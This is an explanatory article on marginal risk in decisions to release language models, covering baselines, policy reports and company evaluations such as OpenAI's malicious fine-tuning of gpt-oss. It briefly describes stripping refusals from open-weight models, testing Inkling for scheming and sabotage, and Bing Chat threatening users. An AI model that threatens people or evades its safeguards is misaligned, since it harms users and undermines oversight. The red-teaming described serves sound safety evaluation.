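# Marginal risk in decisions to release language models

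## What marginal risk means and what it is measured against

Large language models are AI systems trained on very large collections of text and computer code to produce both. The knowledge that lets a model help a chemist or a network administrator can also help someone who wants to make a poison or break into a hospital's computers. Developers of the most capable models therefore test them for dangerous abilities before release. They use the results to decide who gets access and with what safeguards (the refusals, filters, monitoring and security measures that limit misuse or theft).

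Marginal risk is one way to state what such a decision puts at stake. It is the expected harm in a world where the release goes ahead, minus the expected harm in a comparison world where it does not:

marginal risk = R(world with the release) − R(baseline world)

Marginal risk is the expected harm if a model is released minus the expected harm if it is not. Expected harm, written R, is the sum of the harms that might occur, each weighted by its probability. The baseline is the tools, information and models that people would have without the release. Total risk, which companies often call absolute risk, is the whole expected harm from a model, or from all models together, with nothing subtracted for what others have released.

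A new release may have a large total risk but a marginal risk close to zero if an equally dangerous model is already available to everyone. Marginal risk can even be negative, since security staff who download a capable model might fix more vulnerabilities with it than attackers exploit. Neither measure includes the ordinary benefits of a release, which a developer has to weigh separately.

### The possible baselines

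A figure for marginal risk means little until its author names the baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, set out several that developers could use, and the wider debate supplies others. The main candidates are these:

- Textbooks, published papers and search engines. The comparison is between a person with the model and the same person with a library and an internet connection. Amazon's 2025 safety framework looks for help "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools", a wording that leaves open whether other AI models count as tools.
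- Closed models behind safeguards. The developer keeps the model on its own computers and people reach it through a website or a programming interface. How much a malicious user can get out of it depends on how well the safeguards hold.
- Open-weight models already in circulation, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter.
- The developer's own previous model. The UK's AI Security Institute made this comparison in 2024 when it tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
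- A rival's model. A company that compares itself with a rival may conclude that it can relax its own safeguards, because a comparable model with weaker ones is already on offer.
- The world at a past date, such as 2023, with whatever tools existed then.

Williams and colleagues also mention human performance on a set of tasks. This measures ability, and drawing conclusions about harm from it requires further argument.

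Several of these overlap, but the more fundamental difference is whether the baseline changes over time. A fixed baseline is set at a date before capable models existed. A moving baseline includes every model available on the day of the decision, so any developer's release can raise it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a 2025 report from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, uses "marginal risk assessments" only for comparisons with a moving baseline, which it contrasts with "static historical standards". Williams and colleagues also count a comparison with the models of 2023 as marginal risk. Their wider usage is clearer because both methods subtract a baseline risk and differ only in which baseline they use.

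The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) applied three baselines at once in a July 2024 report on open-weight models. It counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from comparable closed models, the risk from less capable models and non-AI technologies such as search engines, and the risk from weights already in wide circulation. In effect, the risk had to exceed whichever baseline was highest. NTIA added that it is not wise to distribute an unsafe system just because equally unsafe ones exist.

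### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone with no relevant training attempts a harmful task, and their chance of success depends on the tools available. Each row of the table adds a tool to those above it.

| What the novice can use | Chance of success | What the new model would add |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines and textbooks | 2% | 5 percentage points |
| Also closed models with safeguards | 3% | 4 percentage points |
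| Also the best existing open-weight model | 6% | 1 percentage point |
| Also the new model | 7% | |

A developer could truthfully report that the same new model adds 5 points, 4 points or 1 point, depending on the baseline. Adding 5 points would sound alarming, while adding 1 would sound negligible.

The 5-point increase over search engines includes 1 point from closed models, 3 from the existing open-weight model, and 1 from the new model. Measuring the new model against search engines therefore attributes to it 4 points that earlier releases had already added. Measuring it against the best open-weight model counts only the 1 point it added, but that figure depends on the order of release. If the new model had come out before the other open-weight model, it would have added 4 points and the other model none.

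An assessor converts percentage points to expected harm by multiplying them by the number of attempts and the damage from each success. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a year and each success does $5 million of damage. The 1-point difference then means 10 additional successes and $50 million of additional expected harm a year. Someone judging by total risk would count the full 7%, or 70 successes and $350 million.

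This calculation assumes that the release doesn't change the number of attempts, which may be wrong. A well-known and easily used model could tempt people who would otherwise have done nothing. If attempts rose to 1,200, there would be 84 successes with the release and 60 without it. The difference would be 24 successes and $120 million, more than double the first answer. Because the success rates are unchanged, a test that measures only those rates will not capture this part of marginal risk.

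### Why the difference is easier to estimate than the total

Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, and there is little evidence for estimating their probability. Williams and colleagues argue that marginal risk is therefore generally easier to measure than absolute risk, since an assessor can often compare two situations without knowing the true probability in either. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem in more ordinary settings. An organization that wants to replace an existing process with an AI system often has no correct answers for grading either one, because outcomes arrive late, cost too much to check or never become known. The paper's framework is designed to compare the two without such answers.

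Because marginal risk is a difference, nobody has to estimate harms that would occur with or without the release, such as attacks by people who never use a language model. Experimenters can measure some of what remains by randomly assigning volunteers to attempt a task with or without the model. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift. The baseline depends on what the group without the model may use, so a trial that gives this group only a search engine cannot produce the 1-point answer in the table.

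The number of attempts and the damage per success are still unknown, but both are multipliers. If each success in the example did ten times the damage, all three answers would grow tenfold, and the new model would still add five times as much risk measured against search engines as against the best open-weight model. A developer can therefore rank releases, or see that one baseline matters far more than another, with only a rough idea of attempts and damage. To judge whether the added risk is acceptable, the developer also needs to estimate how large those two numbers are.

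The advantage also shrinks as the baseline rises. An experimenter needs roughly 270 people in each group to tell a 7% success rate from a 2% one, but about 9,500 to tell 7% from 6%. These figures come from the standard formula for comparing two proportions, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. A small trial that finds no difference between a new model and the best existing one is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

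NTIA also found it hard to judge what a future release would add, because researchers mostly study models that are already out. The agency warned that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model's weights might appear only after the model's release.

### Releasing weights and offering access

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. A developer that keeps them private and offers access over the internet can refuse requests, watch for abuse, close accounts, fix safeguards that fail, and withdraw the model. Publishing the weights gives up most of this control. Anyone can then train the model further, to adapt it to a neglected language or to remove its safeguards, and can run it on private hardware where the developer can't monitor its use. Removing the files from a hosting site does little once copies exist. NTIA gives the example of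 Mistral AI, which distributed its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central point of control.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes open-weight release as "one-directional". A developer can open a closed model later, but nobody can reverse the release. This affects the first term of the formula in two ways. First, the relevant success rate is the one a well-resourced adversary could reach after removing the safeguards and retraining the model, which may be far above what an ordinary user gets from the published version. Second, harm can accumulate for as long as copies circulate. A developer who underestimates the risk of a hosted model can act after discovering the error, but a developer who has published the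 weights mostly cannot.

Staged release is a partial answer, since every step before the last can be reversed. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI gave its model GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then to a wider group through a programming interface, and released the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete.

Open-weight and closed releases differ less in practice than in principle. Users find prompts that get around the safeguards of closed models, and some developers let customers retrain closed models through an interface, which can also weaken those safeguards. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware that few individuals own. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that it remains unclear how much risk open weights add over closed models.

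### From GPT-2 to the open-weights debate

The practice of releasing language models in stages goes back to GPT-2, as does much of the reasoning about what a release adds. OpenAI announced the model in four sizes in February 2019. It published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released the version with 355 million parameters in May, the one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

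Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, gave OpenAI's account of those nine months. They did not use the term marginal risk, but they applied the idea when they suggested comparing two models' potential for misuse by the time and expertise it takes to produce text of a given quality "with the aid of a model versus without it". They also compared GPT-2 with GROVER, a model from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington. GROVER wrote believable news more reliably because of its training data, while GPT-2's broader training might make it easier to misuse in other ways. Neither model was simply the more dangerous one, which makes it difficult to use another developer's model as a baseline.

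Some of the evidence compared each model with the previous release. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University asked people to judge news stories written by different sizes of GPT-2. Readers found hand-picked stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time, and those from the two larger versions about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to real *New York Times* articles. A follow-up without hand-picking found that moving from the second-largest model to the largest made less difference than the previous increase in size. This gave some reassurance about releasing the largest model when the second largest was already public, but the research measured how readers rate single articles, which is only indirect evidence of the harm a disinformation campaign might do.

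Other people built substitutes for GPT-2 in the same months. A student in Munich reproduced the model and decided not to publish it, while a group at Brown University published a similar one. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy could not last, because OpenAI had already described the model and motivated people could replicate it. They added that the effect of one laboratory's decision to publish often depends on what other laboratories publish, and that OpenAI had not known in advance how soon others would catch up. They monitored public forums and found discussion of misuse but no direct misuse, though they acknowledged that governments and skilled criminal groups could be misusing the model undetected.

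The argument returned on a larger scale in 2023, when Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers under a non-commercial license and the weights soon leaked to the public. Two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to express concern. An executive order then required a report from NTIA, which delivered it in the summer of 2024. Before the report came out, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework for assessing marginal risk. The organizations that answered NTIA's call for comments generally favored this kind of analysis. They included Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Some of them had a commercial interest in open release, though the Johns Hopkins center plainly did not. NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor open-weight models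 but did not recommend mandatory restrictions.

Despite agreement on the term, there are four competing views on which baseline to use. Kapoor and colleagues would measure what a release adds to what people can already do with search engines, closed models and other existing means. Several AI companies' safety policies include a comparison with models already available, including those of rivals, on the reasoning that strict safeguards on one model achieve little when a comparable model lacks them. Others favor a baseline fixed at an earlier date because, as *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns, models that each look incrementally safe could together become unacceptably dangerous. The essay *marginal risk is bs* argues for judging total risk, on the grounds that when everyone's lives are at stake, other developers' recklessness does not excuse adding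 to the danger.

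## The case for comparing a release with what people could already do

Restricting even a dangerous language model deprives people of legitimate uses. Researchers lose a system whose workings they could inspect, and a hospital loses one it could run without sending patients' records to another company. People who favor comparing a release with what people could already do accept these losses only if the restriction prevents harm. It prevents none if a malicious person could do the same damage with a search engine, an image editor or a closed model. They therefore think anyone who wants to restrict a model should show that it enables harm that existing technology does not.

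Kapoor and colleagues made a detailed case for this approach in February 2024. The paper's 25 authors came mostly from universities and nonprofit groups, but some worked at companies with a stake in open models, including Meta and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. They argued that people who disagreed about open models were often making different comparisons without saying so. Some researchers had shown that an open model could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Others replied that the same information was on the internet, but both statements can be true. Kapoor and colleagues cited two early trials in which models gave no significant advantage over the internet, and suggested that information might not be the main obstacle to a biological attack. If so, controls on later steps, such as buying the raw materials, could do more good than controls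 on models.

### Six steps, applied to spear phishing

The paper's framework adapts threat modeling, a method that security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. One of the cases it covers is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends an email tailored to its recipient in order to obtain a password or money. Kapoor and colleagues checked an earlier study of the subject, Hazell's *Large Language Models Can Be Used To Effectively Scale Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2023), against each step:

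1. Name the threat. An analyst states who would misuse the model, with what resources and by what method. Hazell did this clearly: a low-skilled criminal plans the campaign and leaves the writing to a language model.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Hazell gave examples of successful scams but did not estimate how much damage spear phishing already does.
3. Describe the existing defenses. Email services and operating systems already filter out many fraudulent messages. Hazell mentioned some defenses, with little analysis of how well they work.
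4. Look for evidence of added risk, given the answers to steps 2 and 3. Here an analyst would ask whether open models help criminals get past the filters, which can catch a fraudulent email whether a person or a machine wrote it. Hazell did not examine this.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to the new risk. Hazell discussed defenses that themselves use AI, but not whether the existing ones would hold up or whether anyone needed more.
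6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Hazell left some unexamined, including the assumption that existing defenses would fail.

Step 4 is harder than it looks, because a filter that stops the same share of emails can still allow more harm if the number of emails grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that filters stop 98% of a scammer's personalized emails and that one in fifty of the rest deceives its recipient. A scammer who writes 100 emails a day gets two past the filters and finds a victim about every 25 days. If a model writes 5,000 a day, the same filters let 100 through, and the scammer finds two victims a day. To keep the harm at its old level, the filters would have to stop 99.96% of the emails.

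Whether that increase counts against open models depends on the baseline. A closed model might also write a scammer's personalized emails, since they often look like ordinary office correspondence. Open release would then add little to what the scammer could do with a closed model, although either model adds a great deal to what one person could write by hand. Kapoor and colleagues allow both comparisons, since the baseline can be the present situation or a hypothetical one, such as a world where the developer offers the same model only through a programming interface.

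Supporters of this comparison expect defenses to adapt, so the added risk on the day of release may not last. A few large email providers can improve phishing filters for almost everyone. Adaptation is slower where thousands of organizations each have to install a software update.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't settle a release decision by itself. It has no method for weighing added risk against added benefit, and it covers only kinds of harm that someone has already thought of. They also deliberately exclude scenarios in which AI systems escape human control.

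### What the scores showed

Kapoor and colleagues picked one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and checked how many of the six steps it completed. Six of the seven studies were incomplete. Their results for step 4 were as follows:

| Kind of misuse | Evidence that open models add risk | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing | None | Whether models help emails get past filters |
| Malware | None | Comparison with the internet or closed models |
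| Disinformation | None | Cost of spreading the content, and whether it persuades anyone |
| Biological weapons | None | Comparison with information on the internet |
| Voice-cloning scams | Some | Direct comparison with closed models and other tools |
| Sexual images made without consent | Some | Comparison with closed models and image editors |
| Child sexual abuse material | Full | |

The last study found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums it covered. Most of the computer-generated material came from Stable Diffusion, an image generator with open weights. The study also described harms that older tools had not caused on this scale, such as extra work for investigators, who must identify real children in need of help among a growing number of artificial images.

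A low score means that the study could not, by itself, show an increase in risk. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the misuse may still be harmful. Their sample was small, and it included studies that were not designed to compare open models with anything else. The voice-cloning paper dates from 2019, several years before the models that prompted the debate. The scores are therefore better evidence that research is missing than that open models are safe.

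Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases themselves, with opposite results. They found considerable added risk in sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 using simpler techniques. But someone with an open image model can train it further to depict a particular person, and anyone who then obtains the altered model can use it without special skill. The developer of a closed model can at least try to block such requests. Many of the open models run on a laptop or a phone, so it was too late to withdraw them. The researchers recommended action against the specially altered models and the distribution of the images, rather than restrictions on general-purpose models. Their clearest example of added harm concerns image generators, so it doesn't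 show that language models add comparable harm.

The other case was the automated search for software vulnerabilities, where they judged the added risk to be low. Attackers had long used fuzzers, programs that feed unexpected input to other software until it fails. The closed model ChatGPT and Meta's open Llama 2 both found the same memory error in a piece of published code. Because defenders ask such questions too, the developer of a closed model can't easily tell which users are planning an attack. The low rating depended on three stated assumptions: that defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to the best tools, that they would invest in using those tools, and that improvements in models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defense.

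Events in 2026 have put that rating in doubt. After a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures nicknamed "Black October", Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the cyber risks of AI models had started to materialize. Lambert also described heavily strained security teams working to patch the flaws, and took this as a sign that the system was holding up. Disclosed vulnerabilities have not necessarily been exploited, and a rise in AI-assisted discovery doesn't show how much open models contributed beyond what closed ones did. Still, the 2024 rating applied to the models of that time and can't justify a release today.

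### Influence on policy

Five months after the paper appeared, NTIA used the same kind of comparison in its report on open-weight models. In the *Background* chapter, which defines its terms, the agency cited the framework and explained that it wanted to avoid restricting open models more strictly than alternatives with a similar balance of benefits and risks. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also cited the framework in its comments. The software platform GitHub, whose policy specialist Peter Cihon co-wrote the paper, told the agency that the available evidence did not justify government restrictions.

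In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA considered restricting the weights of powerful models, monitoring them while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose to monitor. Its *Conclusion* says the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate.

Under the proposed monitoring, officials would first collect evidence, then compare it with thresholds of concern, and finally, if necessary, restrict access or take other measures. FedScoop, a news site that covers technology in the US government, reported that collecting evidence could include compulsory audits and disclosures for both open and closed models. In *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA proposed watching the best closed models for early warning, since open ones were likely to match them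 within months or years. Organizations that gave the agency an estimate put the delay at about six months to a year and a half. The agency conceded that measuring marginal risk would be extremely difficult even for someone who could predict a future model's performance perfectly.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, commissioned a report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate models that cost more than $100 million to train. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised policymakers to center their reasoning on marginal risk. The idea was influential here partly because the report shared contributors with the 2024 paper, which Rishi Bommasani had co-led and three of the report's five senior advisors had co-written.

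The two governments' advisors used "marginal risk" for different comparisons. California's advisors, Bommasani and colleagues, asked whether AI models as a class pose risks beyond those society is used to from earlier technologies, such as search engines. NTIA also subtracted the risk from closed models and from weights already in circulation. In the previous section's invented example, a novice's chance of success rises from 2% with a search engine to 7% with the newest model. The marginal risk is 5 percentage points by California's comparison and 1 point by NTIA's. An official following the California advice could therefore see reason to act on a model when an official using NTIA's conditions would not.

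Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who co-wrote the original paper, returned to the subject in November 2026, when they announced a new research organization. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defenses that don't depend on well-behaved models or on limiting their spread. They call society's resilience the most neglected of these defenses. This develops the fifth step of the framework, but it gives the case against restriction a different basis. The 2024 argument relied heavily on the lack of evidence that open models added harm. If capable models will spread whatever any one government does, resilience is worth building even where the added harm is large.

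In July, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that both the United States and China had signaled plans to restrict open-weight models. The American measures he described would penalize some Chinese companies to protect investment in American models, an aim that has little to do with how much a release helps criminals.

### Who has to prove what

A demand for proof of added harm has a weakness if nobody is collecting the proof. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence can delay the rules that would produce evidence. Their criticism extends beyond marginal risk, and they respond mainly to politicians who opposed SB 1047 and to *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Bommasani and sixteen others. That article called for a high standard of evidence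 before governments adopt "highly committal policy", and listed research on marginal risk among its four milestones. Casper and his co-authors found the milestones easy to agree with but too vague for anyone to tell when researchers had reached them. They added that any forecast of marginal risk will be partly speculative.

Casper and colleagues also argue that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of its causes. Researchers study what they can easily measure, and many depend on technology companies for funding. A clean record can also mislead, as it did before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on its tenth launch. Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's efforts to delay regulation, and they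 criticize the 2024 article for not disclosing five authors' ties to industry. Those ties are a reason to check the article's argument carefully, but they don't refute it.

Misuse is harder to detect with open models because their developers can't monitor use. On cybersecurity, Kapoor and colleagues reported knowing of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. But successful misuse may leave no trace linking it to the model, so the lack of recorded cases is weaker evidence of safety for an open model than for a closed one.

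The proposed solution depends on distinguishing substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning the publication of certain weights. Process regulation governs how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register a model, assess its risks or report incidents. Casper and his co-authors accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, which cost less and supply the missing information. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the fifteen process goals they list and the United States only one, a government institute for AI safety.

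Testing a model before release can make sense even when banning it doesn't. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a release has a 3% chance of adding harm worth 200 units, and that blocking it would sacrifice benefits worth 10. Releasing the model untested has an expected loss of 6, which is less than the 10 lost by blocking it, so a ban would be a mistake. If a reliable test costs 1 unit, the developer pays for it every time but gives up the benefits only in the 3% of cases where the model proves harmful, which reduces the expected loss to 1.3. Even a test that missed half of the harmful models would reduce it to 4.15. The advantage would disappear if tests were very expensive or caught almost nothing.

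Supporters of the marginal-risk approach accept much of this. Kapoor and colleagues asked governments to fund independent research into the risks of open models. The California report, which appeared four months after the criticism, recommends outside assessments, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents. Bommasani and his co-authors also reject the idea that policymakers must wait for observed harm, pointing out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict the damage. They also draw on the history of tobacco, but say they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies.

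Agreement on paper did not ensure that anyone gathered the evidence. The government could follow NTIA's advice against restrictions by doing nothing, but NTIA's monitoring plan needed staff and possibly new legal powers. Within six months of the report, President Trump had revoked the executive order that commissioned it. Casper and his co-authors warned that the revocation might permanently stall a proposed federal rule requiring developers to report on their models and computing power. Meanwhile, developers could keep releasing weights, which could not be recalled if harm was discovered later.

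Researchers still disagree about what should happen while the evidence is inconclusive. Kapoor and colleagues' approach puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a restriction and lets developers release their models until someone meets it. That could take a long time, because NTIA found marginal risk hard to measure. Casper and his co-authors would make developers produce and publish the evidence, though a government would still need to justify a ban.

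Some companies have taken on more of the burden of proof than either approach would require. According to the California report, Anthropic strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) commits that company, which publishes open-weight models, to choosing "the most open option the evidence supports". A lack of evidence then counts against release, which reverses the usual presumption. But the company still judges its own evidence, and outsiders can check that judgment only as far as the company allows.

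## The case for comparing a release with models already available

Someone who is refused help by one language model can try another. If the other model is about as capable and easier to misuse, the refusal prevents little harm. Several developers therefore use a moving baseline when they decide how to release a model. They compare it with the models already available, including their rivals' models.

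Suppose 100 people a year try to plan serious crimes with a company's model, and its safeguards stop 90 of them. If no similar model is available, the safeguards prevent 90 attempts. But if a rival offers a comparable model with hardly any safeguards, and 80 of those 90 people switch to it, the safeguards prevent only 10. The company still pays the same staff to maintain them, and they still turn away some chemists and security researchers with honest purposes. How many people would switch depends on the kind of harm and on the rival's model. If most would, the company could probably reduce more risk by working on something else.

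The argument also concerns a developer's influence. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic argues that if one developer stopped to build better protections while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The cautious developer would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. The marginal risk of going ahead would then be negative. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

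The claim about influence is harder to test than the claim about switching, and it is convenient for any company that wants to continue. If every developer believes it is more careful than its rivals, each has a reason to go ahead, however high the total risk becomes.

Companies make this comparison when they consider publishing a model's weights and when they set the safeguards on a model they host. The evidence is much better for decisions about weights. A company can download other open-weight models, remove their refusals and test them under the same conditions as its own. Nobody can withdraw those models, so the baseline will not fall later. When a company compares safeguards, it has to estimate how well a rival's private filters and monitoring work, and the rival may improve them a week later. However, a company can restore safeguards that it relaxed by mistake, but it can't recall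 published weights.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to release the weights of gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Tests of the finished model would have revealed only part of the danger, since anyone who downloaded the weights could train away its refusals and teach it new skills. For OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, five researchers did both, making gpt-oss as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They called the method malicious fine-tuning.

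For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained gpt-oss on them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. They let the model browse the web while it worked. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The model worked as an agent, writing code over many steps. They then compared the retrained versions with closed and open-weight models on tests of dangerous capabilities.

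They singled out one closed model, OpenAI's own o3. The retrained gpt-oss performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below its "High" level in both biology and cybersecurity. High is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a company's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches High in biology if it gives meaningful help to someone with basic relevant training who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyber operations, for example by finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities automatically. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

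The comparison with other open-weight models was slightly less reassuring. The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might marginally increase the biological capabilities available from open weights but did not substantially advance them. They report that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

Only the comparison with open-weight models concerns marginal risk. OpenAI kept o3 on its own computers, so a malicious person could not have downloaded it, removed its refusals and used it in place of gpt-oss. OpenAI used the comparison with o3 to show that gpt-oss, even after hostile retraining, stayed below the level at which it would have required stronger safeguards. That judgment concerns gpt-oss's own ability and would have been the same if no other open-weight model had existed.

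Both comparisons favored release, so the study does not show which one OpenAI would have followed if they had conflicted. If a model crossed the High threshold when an equally capable open-weight model was already available, the threshold would count against release and the marginal comparison would count in favor. The reverse would be true if a model stayed just below High but was far more capable than every other open-weight model.

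The study's main strength is that it tested something close to what a skilled and well-funded adversary could produce. Few criminal groups could match OpenAI's experience in training its own model. But the tests only approximate real attacks, and people often find ways to get more out of a model after its release. Under its framework, OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

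### Whether Inkling made misuse easier

Thinking Machines Lab, which is committed to the most open release its evidence supports, had to decide in 2026 whether to publish the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Neither was among the most capable models of the time, so the company mainly asked whether publishing them would add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed.

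Thinking Machines Lab considered it important, but not sufficient, that a model does not advance the most dangerous capabilities available. It also asked whether Inkling could make harmful capabilities easier to use, because Inkling accepts images and audio as well as text, is easy to customize, and is accessible to more people.

An example, again with invented numbers, shows why ease of use matters. Two open-weight models get identical scores on every test of dangerous ability, but the older one takes weeks of skilled work to set up. Only 50 people with harmful intentions manage to set it up, and 2% of them, or one person, succeed in what they are planning. The newer model runs after a single command, so 1,000 such people use it, and at the same success rate 20 of them succeed. A developer who compared only the test scores would conclude that the newer model added no risk.

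The company's evidence came from three kinds of tests:

- Its own staff tested the models' knowledge of weapons and offensive cybersecurity, and whether the models could put that knowledge to use in realistic settings. They also made direct requests for harmful content, observed the models' behavior when they could use tools, and presented harmful requests alongside harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio.
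- Four outside organizations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for the model, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for signs that the model would scheme, sabotage its work or notice that it was being tested.
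- A fine-tuning study, like the one on gpt-oss, tried to elicit the models' worst-case capabilities.

Both models' results on all the internal tests were in line with those of other open-weight models. Thinking Machines Lab concluded from the evidence as a whole that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

This conclusion is more credible than a company's word alone because four outside groups were involved. But scores can't settle the question about ease of use. To answer it directly, an experimenter would have to give people of similar skill either Inkling or an older open-weight model and compare how far each group got. Even that experiment would not show how many more people would try.

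The comparison is also more relevant to some of these harms than to others. Someone who wants to build a weapon has a reason to look for the least guarded model, so releasing one that is no easier to misuse than existing models may add little risk. A teenager in distress will probably use whichever model is at hand rather than look for one with weak safeguards, so a bad response from that model still matters even if another would have responded the same way.

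The comparison was possible because Inkling was less capable than the leading models. If a company's model is more capable than any already available, the company has no substitute to point to, and the same reasoning would count against publishing the weights. The approach therefore gives the most freedom to developers who follow others and little support to the first company to release a model with a new dangerous ability.

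### A comparison step for all open-weight developers

In their November 2026 guidance on open-weight models, Tse and colleagues ask developers to test a model against both existing tools and closed models as a standard step before release. If the model only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to get elsewhere, they consider the added risk minimal. They also observe that most evaluations still do not make these comparisons systematically.

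The comparison determines how much scrutiny the release should receive. A model more capable than the best closed models needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. One that roughly matches them needs standardized tests and shared safety guidance. A model well below them needs only a simplified evaluation and self-governance by developers and users.

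These tiers compare an open model's ability with that of the best closed models, which is a questionable way to estimate what its release adds. Suppose a closed model could raise a novice's chance of completing a harmful task to 10% if it answered every question, but its safeguards keep the chance at 3%. An open-weight model of the same ability would fall in the middle tier because it only matches the closed one. But once someone removed its refusals, it could raise the novice's chance to 10%, more than triple what it was before the release. Comparing the new model with other open-weight models, as OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab did, avoids this mistake.

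Other parts of the guidance partly correct for the problem. Tse and colleagues want developers to treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because more people can modify it. They also set "red lines" for the most serious dangers, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. A developer whose model crosses one must suspend the release and evaluate the model again, even if the model only matches others already available. Developers can therefore use the comparison with available models to decide how closely to examine a release, but not to justify releasing a model that crosses a red line.

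Tse and colleagues also warn that a comparison on the day of release does not establish how much harm will follow. Their example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that works through problems step by step before it answers. If users can get around such a model's refusals, its stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical, and additional training can further weaken its protections. They recommend that developers repeat the relevant tests whenever they change the model's training data, training methods, design, use of tools or form of release. For example, a developer that had offered a model only through an interface could not use its earlier test results to justify publishing the weights.

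### OpenAI's competitor clause

A company that hosts its own model can use the same reasoning to justify weaker safeguards. Some policies include a competitor clause, which lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival has a comparable model with weaker ones. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* includes one.

The framework has two capability thresholds. High covers abilities that significantly increase existing dangers. Critical covers abilities that could create a new kind of danger with no ready precedent, such as helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new biological agent. Both thresholds concern harm on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's top leadership makes the decision, and a committee of the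 board oversees the process.

The competitor clause applies if another developer creates or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that this could raise the risk in the world so much that its own safeguards would achieve less. If it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may reduce the safeguards it requires in that field, but it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and must acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support its claim that they are.

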